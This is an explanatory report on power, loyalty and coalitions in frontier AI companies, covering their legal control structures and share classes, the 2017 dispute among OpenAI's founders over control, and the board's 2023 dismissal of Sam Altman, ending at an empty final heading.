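# Power, loyalty and coalitions in frontier AI companies

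## Who holds power in an AI company

A frontier AI company trains AI models at or near the limit of what such systems can do. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are standalone companies. Google DeepMind belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet. Meta builds AI models and also runs Facebook and Instagram. xAI, which Elon Musk founded, has been part of his rocket company SpaceX since early 2026. Directors, shareholders and a chief executive share power over each developer, and company law sets out who may decide what.

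Legal authority to make a decision does not guarantee that the decision will hold. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later, Altman was back and most of the directors responsible were on their way out (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). To explain an outcome like that, one has to know who has the right to decide and which people they cannot do without.

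### Staff, money and computing power

Few people know how to train a frontier model, and they can take that knowledge elsewhere. A Bloomberg story reposted by the blog plawiuk (2023) put OpenAI engineers' pay at $800,000 a year and attributed their leverage to their rare skills. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 750 employees threatened to quit over Altman's dismissal. In *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023), Karen Brenner of New York University's business school said that such a departure "calls the whole enterprise into question".

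Investors matter because the sums are so large. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market in November 2026, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX had set the previous record, $75 billion, in June. Much of this money goes on computing power, which only a few companies, some of them competitors, can supply on the necessary scale. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) lists a contract under which Anthropic pays SpaceX, the owner of its rival xAI, $1.25 billion a month for computing. Amazon and Google have even closer ties to Anthropic, since they supply it with computing, sell its models to their cloud customers and own shares in it.

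Dependence is one party's need for something that another party supplies, and it is greater when there are few other suppliers. Usually each party depends on the other. A company depends on researchers it cannot replace, and those researchers also depend on the company if their savings consist of its shares. Similarly, a cloud provider that has built data centres for one very large customer depends on that customer.

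### The legal chain of command

Formal control is the legal right to decide, which a person or body may hold through a charter, a board seat, votes or a contract. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware law shows the usual arrangement. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board directs the business unless the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding document, provides otherwise. Officers such as the chief executive hold their posts on terms that the bylaws or the board determine. Shareholders with a majority of the votes can normally remove directors, with or without cause. (Where directors serve staggered terms, the default rule requires a cause.)

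A majority owner who wants a new chief executive therefore has to go through the board. John Gorman, the majority shareholder of Westech, could not elect most of its directors because of a voting agreement, so he adopted a bylaw that let shareholders dismiss officers directly and used it to dismiss the chief executive. A Delaware court struck the bylaw down in 2015. According to the law firm Hodgson Russ' *Gorman v. Salamone*, the court reasoned that choosing officers is among a board's most important functions, and that shareholders cannot take it over unless the certificate of incorporation allows them to.

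SpaceX departs far from the default. Only its Class B shareholders can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, and he controls the Class B votes. In a letter reported by Fortune (2026), critics who oversee investment funds pointed out that Musk can lose the job only by voting against himself.

**Nonprofit control.** In most companies the chain of command ends with the shareholders. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so when one controls a company, the chain ends with the nonprofit's board. OpenAI worked this way from 2019, when it set up a for-profit subsidiary. By late 2023 Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on its board, and investors could not vote the directors out.

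A restructuring in October 2025 kept OpenAI's nonprofit in control on new terms. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the operating company, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time. It has this power with only 26% of the shares. At the restructuring, Microsoft held about 27%, and staff and other investors held 47%. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also records that the nonprofit retains control.

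The campaign group Not For Private Gain, which had opposed OpenAI's original plan, found two weaknesses in this control. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) notes that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove directors, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The second weakness is that almost the same people sit on both boards, so the Foundation's directors would mostly be supervising themselves. Delaware's attorney general sought to address this second problem. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors must not sit on the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, now fill that role. Two people are only a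 small check, but Kolter's committee can halt the release of a model.

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a type of for-profit company. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires their directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct affects, and a public benefit named in the company's certificate of incorporation. This duty is loose, because directors meet it if their decision is informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgment could have approved it. Members of the public cannot sue to enforce the duty, but shareholders can if they together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less.

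This threshold is very high for a private company of OpenAI's size. CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* reports a 2026 share purchase that valued OpenAI at $852 billion, so a 2% stake would be worth about $17 billion. The legal form lets directors favour the mission over profit but does little to require it. OpenAI's agreements with the two attorneys general go further by requiring its directors to consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security.

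**Share classes.** A company can issue shares that carry different numbers of votes. Suppose a founder keeps 10% of the shares at ten votes each, and the public buys the other 90% at one vote each. The founder then has 100 votes for every 90 the public has, or nearly 53% of the vote with a tenth of the shares. Shares like the founder's are called supervoting shares, and they have become common. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, counted more than one share class in 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites his count and adds that 41% of all new listings that year had more than one class, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

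Musk holds 42% of SpaceX's equity and 79% of the votes, according to the fund overseers' letter, while Axios put his share of the votes at 85.1% before the listing. Either share is enough to outvote all the other shareholders, and SpaceX's *S-1/A*, its amended listing document, confirms that he can elect the entire board. Anthropic's founders have 50.1% of the vote on general matters, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, elects most of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

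| Company | Who holds the final vote in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that appoints all directors and can replace them |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust for a majority of the board; the founders, with 50.1%, for most other shareholder votes |
| Google DeepMind | Its parent, Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the votes through supervoting shares |
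| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, through supervoting shares |
| xAI | Elon Musk, through control of SpaceX |

### Staff shares and tender offers

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, or in units that later turn into shares. Employees earn these in instalments, commonly over four years, a process called vesting. Those who leave forfeit whatever has not yet vested, which gives people a reason to stay. In a private company, even vested shares are hard to turn into money, because there is no public market and the company usually restricts sales.

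Staff of a private company can sell shares through a tender offer, in which investors buy at a set price in a sale that the company arranges or permits. In December 2024 the Japanese investment group SoftBank offered OpenAI's current and former staff $210 a share for up to $1.6 billion of stock. Fortune (2024), citing a source with knowledge of the deal, reported that only people who had held their units for more than two years could take part, and that they had until 24 December to decide. Clark (2025), in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*, described a planned sale nearly four times as large, and OpenAI itself bought the stock in the 2026 sale of about $7 billion.

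At the SoftBank price of $210 a share, an employee selling 10,000 eligible shares would receive $2.1 million before tax. If the sale collapsed, the employee would keep the shares, and the loss would depend on what a later buyer would pay. OpenAI's valuation had doubled over the preceding year. If a crisis wiped out that gain, the next offer might be $105 a share, or $1.05 million for the holding. An employee who thought this outcome and a full recovery equally likely would expect to receive $1.575 million later, $525,000 less than from the original sale. If no buyer ever came back, the employee would lose the whole $2.1 million.

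A threatened share sale gives hundreds of employees the same financial reason to want whatever would rescue it. This situation arose at OpenAI in 2023, after Altman was fired. Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023) relayed a report that a staff sale in its final stages was in doubt. The Loadstar quoted a report from The Information that three former employees who had planned to sell now expected no deal or a lower price. Heeter and Clark's *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* reported that the sale was back on track once Altman was reinstated. The timing shows that staff had a financial stake in Altman's return, but not how many of them acted for that reason.

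After a stock market listing, employees can sell shares on an exchange without needing their employer to organise a buyer, and they can better afford to resign. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026).

### Deciding without the right to decide

Power is the ability to get an outcome that others would otherwise have prevented or not brought about. Authority is power that the people subject to it accept as rightful. Influence is the effect that advice, information or pressure has on someone else's decision, whether or not it settles the matter.

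Imagine a company whose five directors must decide whether to release a new model, and four of them want to. The head of research, who has no seat on the board, believes the model is unsafe. She tells the directors that she will resign if they release it, that thirty of the forty people able to train the next model will follow her, and that a rival has offered them all jobs. The directors conclude that the next model is worth more than this launch, and vote unanimously to wait.

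The minutes of that meeting would record the decision as the board's, and legally it was, but the head of research determined it. She could do so only because the directors could not quickly replace the team, her colleagues really would have left with her, and they had somewhere to go. If the directors had doubted any of this, they might not have given in. She still had no authority over the decision, because the directors gave way to a threat. She would have had authority if they had deferred to her because they thought safety was properly hers to judge.

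The head of research might also have succeeded without a threat. Directors seldom test a model themselves. They read a report instead, and Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on what the company's officers tell them. If the head of research writes the only safety report the board sees, and the board always follows it, she has real authority, meaning effective control over a decision regardless of who has the legal right to make it.

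Members who dislike an organisation's course can leave (exit) or stay and object (voice). The head of research used the prospect of exit to give objections more force. Loyalty is attachment that makes people stay, or support a leader, when leaving or opposing would serve their interests better. It can strengthen a board or ruin its plans, depending on whom the staff are attached to.

A coalition is a set of people or bodies whose joint support is enough to carry or block a decision. For example, shareholders other than the OpenAI Foundation need two-thirds of the votes to remove one of OpenAI's directors. If votes match the stakes of October 2025, these shareholders have 74%. But the Foundation can block them if it finds allies with about another 7.4%, and Microsoft alone has far more than that. The exact figures will have changed as OpenAI issued new shares.

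In 2023, Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, but it could withhold the computing power that OpenAI's products ran on. Confino called this Microsoft's trump card. Brenner said that investors in OpenAI lacked formal rights, but "they have a lot to say because they provide the capital".

The right to appoint directors gives only indirect influence over a company's daily decisions. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the safety committee has to intervene if it disagrees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he could recall no explicit requirement in Anthropic's listing document that such a decision go to the board.

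### How good the evidence is

The best evidence about these struggles comes from litigation. Witnesses in a deposition answer the other side's lawyers under oath before any trial, and trial exhibits include emails and messages that people wrote as events happened. But witnesses forget or protect themselves, and lawyers choose the exhibits that help their client.

The record on OpenAI is the fullest because Musk, a co-founder who also owns a competitor, sued the company, and the case made private correspondence and sworn testimony public. No comparable lawsuit has revealed the inner workings of Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so the larger amount of documented conflict at OpenAI is weak evidence that it has had more conflict.

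Securities filings are reliable on share classes and voting rights because a company can be held liable for misleading investors in them. However, American regulators do not vouch for their accuracy, as the cover of Anthropic's filing states, and filings describe the rights people hold but not how they use them. OpenAI has so far disclosed less to the public. Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that the company confidentially submitted a draft listing document in June 2026.

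Journalists supply most of what is known about motives, bargaining and staff share sales, often from anonymous sources who may want a particular version published. Company statements are good evidence of what a company has promised but weak evidence of why it acted. Some of the most important documents are not available outside the companies. According to Not For Private Gain, for example, OpenAI has never published the September 2024 document that appears to set out the full powers of its safety committee.

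## The dispute over control among OpenAI's founders, 2015 to 2018

OpenAI's founders fought over control of the organization in 2017, six years before its board dismissed Sam Altman. Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever agreed that their nonprofit laboratory needed a for-profit company to raise enough money. They could not agree on who would control that company, and Musk left the board in February 2018. Most of the evidence about the dispute comes from the lawsuit Musk brought in 2024.

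### What each founder brought

In May 2015 Altman, who ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that people would build advanced AI in any case and that someone other than Google should do it first. A month later he proposed a nonprofit that would own the technology, with a governing group of five that included himself and Musk. Musk answered, "Agree on all." The exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives*, which compiles court exhibits and emails that OpenAI released and is posted on the forum LessWrong.

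Musk brought money and fame. He thought that announcing $100 million would look hopeless beside Google's spending, told the others to announce $1 billion, and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. He gave far less, a total of $38,191,066 between 2016 and 2020, according to trial documents reported in Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. Other donors gave more than $90 million, according to an OpenAI post that Fortune (2024) summarised. But in late 2017 Musk put his share of the cash at 70%, according to Brockman's notes in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026). If he was right, OpenAI depended on him much more during the talks than the final totals suggest.

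Musk also had connections. Brockman acknowledged at the trial that he could not have called Microsoft's chief executive himself to ask for computing power, according to *Live updates*, a daily record of the trial by the local television station KTVU.

Sutskever was a leading AI researcher at Google. Fortune (2023) reported that Musk later described recruiting him as the key moment in the end of Musk's friendship with Google co-founder Larry Page. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman warned that Google's DeepMind was about to make the whole team large counteroffers. Musk's first response was to ask whether Sutskever had given a solid yes. The month before, Sutskever himself had worried in a text message that the work would become very stressful and that this would be hard to stop because Musk was paying for it.

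Brockman, an early employee of the payments company Stripe, handled hiring. By early 2016 each member of the founding team earned $275,000 a year, plus stock in Altman's incubator. Facebook's AI laboratory had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million a year. Musk knew that people who had turned down that much money could leave at any time, and he told Brockman to raise OpenAI's offers and do whatever it took.

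### The firm as a political coalition

*The Business Firm as a Political Coalition* (1962), by the organisation theorist James March, describes a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and others who want different things. Economists at the time usually treated a firm as a single decision-maker whose only aim was profit. March developed his theory with the economist Richard Cyert in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). In their theory, a firm has no goals until its members bargain over them, and each member joins or stays only on certain terms.

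Those terms include side payments, meaning whatever a member receives for taking part. Besides money, members ask for policy commitments, such as a promise to fund a certain line of research. Such a promise changes what the firm does, so a coalition that makes one to win a new member also changes its goals. An owner therefore can't buy everyone's obedience with wages and then set the firm's aims alone.

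Promises to different members may contradict one another. Cyert and March argued that firms can tolerate this because they seldom have to keep all their promises at once. A manufacturer pressed both to keep production steady and to satisfy its customers will attend to one demand first and the other later. The conflict remains, which is why they called this "quasi-resolution". Vague goals help because everyone can endorse them. Slack, the resources a firm has beyond what it needs to keep its members, also helps. Unresolved disagreements should therefore emerge when money gets tight or when one decision affects several promises at once.

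OpenAI's first two years fit this theory well. All four founders could endorse an AI that would benefit humanity as a whole, but they had not settled what kind of organisation should build it. In November 2015 Musk suggested that an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably work better than a nonprofit alone. The others preferred a nonprofit, Musk went along, and they all turned to hiring.

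The question of control came up again when OpenAI faced much higher spending on computing power. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, with spending to rise exponentially every year. He thought less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI later defined as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. On 11 August OpenAI's software beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk wrote that this was the "triggering event" for OpenAI's next step. The founders now had to decide together how to fund OpenAI, what legal form it should take and who would control it.

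### Shares, seats and the top job

Brockman and Sutskever set out their position in late August to Shivon Zilis, an adviser who acted as go-between with Musk. They wanted an ironclad agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI, and that power over the company would be spread more widely after two or three years. They would accept Musk having more control the more time he gave the company. Zilis thought five to ten hours a week might be enough to give him nearly full control for the initial period. Musk replied seven minutes after she sent her notes, saying he found this "very annoying" and telling her to encourage the two to start their own company.

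| | Musk | Altman | Brockman and Sutskever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | A majority: 90% at first, according to Altman's testimony, and 50–60% by early September | Larger stakes for Brockman and Sutskever than Musk proposed | Equal shares to begin with, perhaps more for whoever put in cash |
| Board | Four of the first seven seats, falling to a quarter of sixteen | No total control for one person | A guarantee that any one person's control would end |
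| Chief executive | Himself | Himself | Doubts about why either man needed the title |

At a meeting in late August, the others refused to give Musk control. Brockman testified that Musk sat thinking for several minutes, said "I decline", and stormed around the table so angrily that Brockman expected Musk to hit him. TechCrunch's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* also reports that Musk's lawyer mocked this account as a complaint that Musk had been "mean".

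The talks continued anyway. On 13 September Musk asked for the right to appoint four directors instead of the three under discussion. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats between them, so the fourth seat would give Musk a majority instead of an even split. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to twelve or sixteen members.

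His own rules weakened that promise. A new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so on a board of seven any two directors could block an appointment. Once Musk had filled his four seats with people who followed his lead, he could have kept his majority for as long as he liked. Altman later testified that Musk would not sign a contract limiting his control to the early period (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026).

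Musk was OpenAI's largest backer and thought his shares should reflect that. In a post published with a set of emails, OpenAI (2024) wrote that he spoke of needing $80 billion for a city on Mars. Altman testified that when the others asked who would have control after Musk's death, Musk said perhaps it should pass to his children. The remarks about Mars and his children are reported only by parties Musk was suing, but his demands for most of the shares and for initial control appear in messages from the time.

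### The objection to one person's control

On 20 September Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman, with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". He and Brockman had been about to make a final commitment to Musk's terms. They wrote that those terms gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he did not want such control, but they no longer believed he would give it up. He had insisted on becoming chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, though he also said he hated the job.

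Musk had argued that Sutskever and Brockman's greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because a company on track to AGI would matter much more than any individual in it. The threat of exit protects people only while the organisation depends on them, and success would reduce that dependence. The terms also included a non-solicit agreement, which normally stops people who leave from recruiting their former colleagues. Sutskever and Brockman could still have left, but they would have had trouble taking a team with them.

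The two also criticized Altman. They credited him with standing up to Musk when they themselves were ready to ignore the question of long-term control, but said they could not fully trust his judgment. They wrote that his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had influenced their own decisions.

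Musk answered nine minutes later, according to the timestamps in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. He told them they could either do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would give no more money until they firmly committed to staying. The next morning Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

Coalition theory explains why this disagreement did not surface for two years better than it explains why no bargain could resolve it. Sutskever and Brockman offered side payments to keep Musk, saying they would give up equity and make themselves easy to fire. But Musk could not compensate them with shares for the risk of his control, because they believed that risk fell on the whole world. A binding limit on his control might have saved the deal, since both sides said they accepted that his control would be temporary.

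### Who could have continued without the others

Brockman and Sutskever bargained as a pair throughout. With the two counted as one party, seven combinations of founders were possible in autumn 2017.

| Who stays | Could they have continued? |
|---|---|
| All four | Yes, if they settled who had the final say |
| Musk, Brockman, Sutskever | Yes, but without the man the pair relied on to stand up to Musk |
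| Altman, Brockman, Sutskever | Yes, if Altman could replace Musk's money |
| Musk, Altman | Doubtful, with money and contacts but nobody to lead the research |
| Brockman, Sutskever | Perhaps, with outside investors |
| Musk | Only by starting again, for example inside Tesla |
| Altman | No |

The Shapley–Shubik index, a standard measure of voting power, can be applied to the founders by treating Brockman and Sutskever as one party and Musk and Altman as two others. A party's power is the share of the six possible joining orders in which its arrival makes the organisation workable. If OpenAI needed the pair plus at least one of Musk and Altman to raise money, the pair's arrival would do this in four orders, and Musk's and Altman's in one each. The pair would therefore have two-thirds of the power and the other two men a sixth each. If only Musk could supply the money, he and the pair would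 each have half the power, and Altman would have none.

Altman's position therefore depended on whether the others believed he could replace Musk's money, and it was far from clear that he could. After the talks collapsed, Brockman and Sutskever thought they could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. In November Musk told them that nobody would give them the $10 billion they had in mind. He may well have believed this, since he had asked wealthy friends for money without success, but the claim also made him look indispensable.

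Musk and Altman both courted the pair. Musk gave the founders four Tesla cars worth $248,295 in total, and Brockman testified that he felt Musk "was buttering us up". Altman had made a $10 million arrangement with Brockman. Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's wealth, told Musk about it in August 2017 and predicted that Brockman would naturally feel more allegiance to Altman as a result. Brockman denied at the trial that he had concealed the arrangement, though he agreed that Musk had not known of it. The arrangement did not stop Brockman from signing the email that questioned Altman's motives in September 2017.

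Altman also sided with Brockman and Sutskever over shares. He testified that Musk's proposals did not reflect the work the other founders had done and that he "really wanted to stand up for Greg and Ilya". His most valuable offer, recorded in Brockman's notes of a conversation on 6 November 2017, was that if the two were not going to be happy with the nonprofit, they should all work out a for-profit instead. He told them that his own views "pale in comparison to making you guys fully happy". He was leaving the choice to the pair, from whom Musk had demanded commitments. Less than seven weeks earlier, Altman had assured Musk of his enthusiasm for the nonprofit.

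According to OpenAI's 2026 post, Musk's conditions for continuing with the nonprofit were two more board seats, a promise from the pair not to quit for some time, and a non-solicit agreement. The pair never accepted these conditions.

### Musk's departure

In November 2017, Brockman listed three ways forward in a private journal, which he later surrendered in the lawsuit. In order of preference, they were a for-profit with a suitable control structure, a nonprofit with a lot of funding, or "us quitting and doing our own thing". He also wrote of Musk that "the true answer is that we want him out". The others considered removing Musk from the board, but Sutskever felt this would be morally wrong, and they decided to see how much money the nonprofit could raise, which in Cyert and March's terms meant going back to dealing with one demand at a time.

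In January 2018 the founders discussed raising $10 billion through an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public. According to OpenAI, Musk agreed at first. Some of the safety staff had concerns, and by 31 January Musk had decided that the sale would destroy OpenAI's credibility. He wrote that OpenAI was on a path of certain failure relative to Google, and that either things would change and he would become much more involved, or his involvement would drop to near zero.

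The next day Musk endorsed a proposal from Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher he had hired at Tesla, that OpenAI should attach itself to Tesla and be funded by its revenue. Brockman testified that he disliked the idea because the research would be secret and Tesla might divert it into self-driving cars. Brockman, Sutskever and Altman were all unwilling to move, so Musk had no coalition left inside OpenAI.

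Musk said goodbye to the staff that February. Josh Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, testified that he called Musk's plan to race towards AGI unsafe and reckless, and that Musk called him a jackass. Musk kept some ties to OpenAI. The company's lawyer read out emails in which Musk said he would try to move people from OpenAI to Tesla and asked an ally to stay close and "keep info flowing".

OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in March 2019 and soon took money from Microsoft. Altman had sent Musk a draft of the announcement, and Musk asked only that it make clear he had no financial interest in the new entity. OpenAI says it offered him shares several times and that he declined. In October 2022, after reading that investors might value OpenAI at about $20 billion, Musk texted Altman that this was "a bait and switch".

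### A stolen charity or a failed bid for control

Musk told the jury that the case was simple, because "it's not OK to steal a charity". He testified that he gave his money and his name because OpenAI was a nonprofit, and that he did not object to a for-profit arm that served it. In his view, the wrong came later, when most of the nonprofit's value moved into the for-profit company and enriched Altman, Brockman and Microsoft. OpenAI attributes the suit to jealousy and regret. Its lawyers argued that nobody had promised OpenAI would remain a nonprofit forever and that Musk's donations came with no conditions. They said he wanted sole control, left when he could not have it, and sued once OpenAI was a serious competitor to his own AI company.

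The 2017 documents are evidence that Musk did not oppose a for-profit on principle. He had Birchall register a public benefit corporation for the purpose that September. According to notes of a call around the same time, Musk said that the nonprofit should still exist "in some form", which is consistent with his narrower complaint about how much the charity later gave up.

Brockman's journal is more awkward for OpenAI. On 22 September 2017 Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with the nonprofit and knew they would have to guarantee that they would stay, but by 6 November they had concluded that they "truly want the b-corp", meaning the for-profit. Brockman wrote that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end", and that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". He said in court that he had been considering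 whether to force Musk off the board, which they did not do. OpenAI adds that Brockman and Sutskever refused Musk's conditions because they did not want to make a promise they might break.

Musk testified that he kept funding OpenAI because of commitments to keep it a nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyer said that Musk's regular donations of $5 million a quarter had already stopped in May 2017, while TechCrunch reported that they ended after the August meeting. On either account, his contributions after September seem to have been mainly the office rent, which he paid until 2020.

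Musk's lawyers also read out a journal entry from that August in which Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. Brockman's stake is now worth about $30 billion. He clearly had a financial interest in a for-profit, but that does not make his objection to Musk's control insincere. The two sides' accounts are also compatible, since Musk may have sought sole control in 2017 and still have had a fair complaint about what the others did after he left.

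On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding as her own, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment "as untimely", along with the claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. Goldman reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) that the jury applied a three-year limit and did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure.

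Asked why he did not sue in 2018, Musk said that thinking someone might steal your car is not the same as someone stealing it. The jury did not accept that the period for filing suit had started so late. Musk said he would appeal, and the judge said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

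## Why OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman as directors. The company announced that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications" with the board (O'Brien, 2023), but gave no examples. Most of the detail came out later, through testimony in Musk's lawsuit.

Sutskever gave the fullest account, in a deposition on 1 October 2025. He was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, and he voted for the dismissal. He had conflicting interests when he testified, because he was running a competitor, Safe Superintelligence, but still had a financial stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers.

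### How a majority formed

Sutskever had doubted Altman since at least 2017, when he and Brockman wrote that they could not fully trust Altman's judgment. He testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the dismissal. Removing him had not seemed feasible, and Sutskever was waiting until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam".

Only the directors' votes mattered, since investors had none. Altman himself had taken no shares when he became chief executive of the for-profit company. (He confirmed in court that he has an indirect interest through Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg.)

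At the start of 2023 the board had nine members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Helen Toner, a director at a Georgetown University research centre; Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, who had been the go-between with Musk; and Will Hurd, a former congressman. *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* (Loeber) lists all nine from OpenAI's 2021 tax filing, along with Holden Karnofsky, whose seat Toner seems to have taken that year. Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd had left by November (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

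Hoffman said in March that he was leaving to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, since he had co-founded Inflection AI, which makes a rival chatbot. But Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board* (2023) cites people familiar with the matter who said Altman had insisted that he leave. If so, Altman pushed out an experienced director who might have defended him.

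That left Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and the three independent directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. Sutskever and the independent directors dismissed Altman. The table is based on the assumptions that these four needed a majority of the whole board and that every other director would have backed Altman.

| Directors on the board | Votes needed | Could the four dismiss Altman? |
|---|---|---|
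| Nine, as at the start of 2023 | Five | No |
| Eight | Five | No |
| Seven | Four | Yes |
| Six, as in November 2023 | Four | Yes, if all four agreed |

Hoffman's vote alone would not have saved Altman, because the four directors who voted to remove him would still have been a majority on a board of seven. At least two of the three departed directors would have had to stay and support him. Hoffman might still have changed the outcome by persuading one of the four to vote differently.

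Altman had been trying to add directors in the months before his dismissal, according to Semafor, but the board kept disagreeing about whom to appoint. If two directors loyal to him had joined, the four directors who dismissed him would no longer have had a majority.

In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever recalled, praised Anthropic. Sutskever considered this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, talked with Altman about asking her to leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. If she had left, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley would still have had three of the five votes, enough to remove Altman. If an ally of Altman had then taken her seat, the board would have split three against three. Sutskever was waiting for an opportunity to remove Altman, but his support for removing Toner suggests that he was not working to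 assemble these particular four votes, and he may not have known whose votes he would have.

### The 52-page memo

According to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, Toner testified that a starting point for the dismissal was Sutskever's decision to confide in her. The two had not talked often that year. Sutskever then spoke with all three independent directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo.

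Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, who had no vote on the board. Sutskever took her evidence to the independent directors, who could vote but saw little of the executives' daily work. In court in 2026, he said he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd.

On the first page, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. In one example, Altman had told Sutskever and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. In another, Altman had neither accepted nor rejected conditions set by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He also sent the board a similar memo about Brockman, which Musk's lawyers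 had not obtained by the time of the deposition.

Sending the memo to the whole board would have meant sending it to Altman and Brockman. Sutskever feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He also worried about leaks, so he used self-deleting email.

The secrecy made the claims harder to check. OpenAI's lawyer went through the memo with Sutskever and asked where he had got each claim and whom he had consulted.

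| Claim in the memo | Sutskever's source | Person he did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Altman misrepresented the view of Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, on whether a model needed a safety review | Murati | Kwon |
| Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour | Murati, relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another executive | Lightcap |
| Stripe had in effect fired Brockman | Murati | Brockman |
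| Altman retaliated subtly after Murati gave him feedback | Murati | Diane Yoon, who was at some of their meetings |

Asked why he had not spoken to these people, Sutskever said it had not occurred to him, because he "fully believed" Murati. He did not know whether the model in question, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the safety review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. In the memo he had suggested that the directors talk to two other colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he did not know whether anyone had.

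Sutskever said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also said he had learned no facts that changed his view. The weaknesses in his evidence are serious for the claims about Y Combinator and Stripe, which reached him through at least one other person, but matter less for the episode with Pachocki, which he had seen himself.

Amodei had also kept notes on Altman. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of the *New Yorker* described the documents that Amodei, Sutskever and others compiled as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026).

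### What the board was not told

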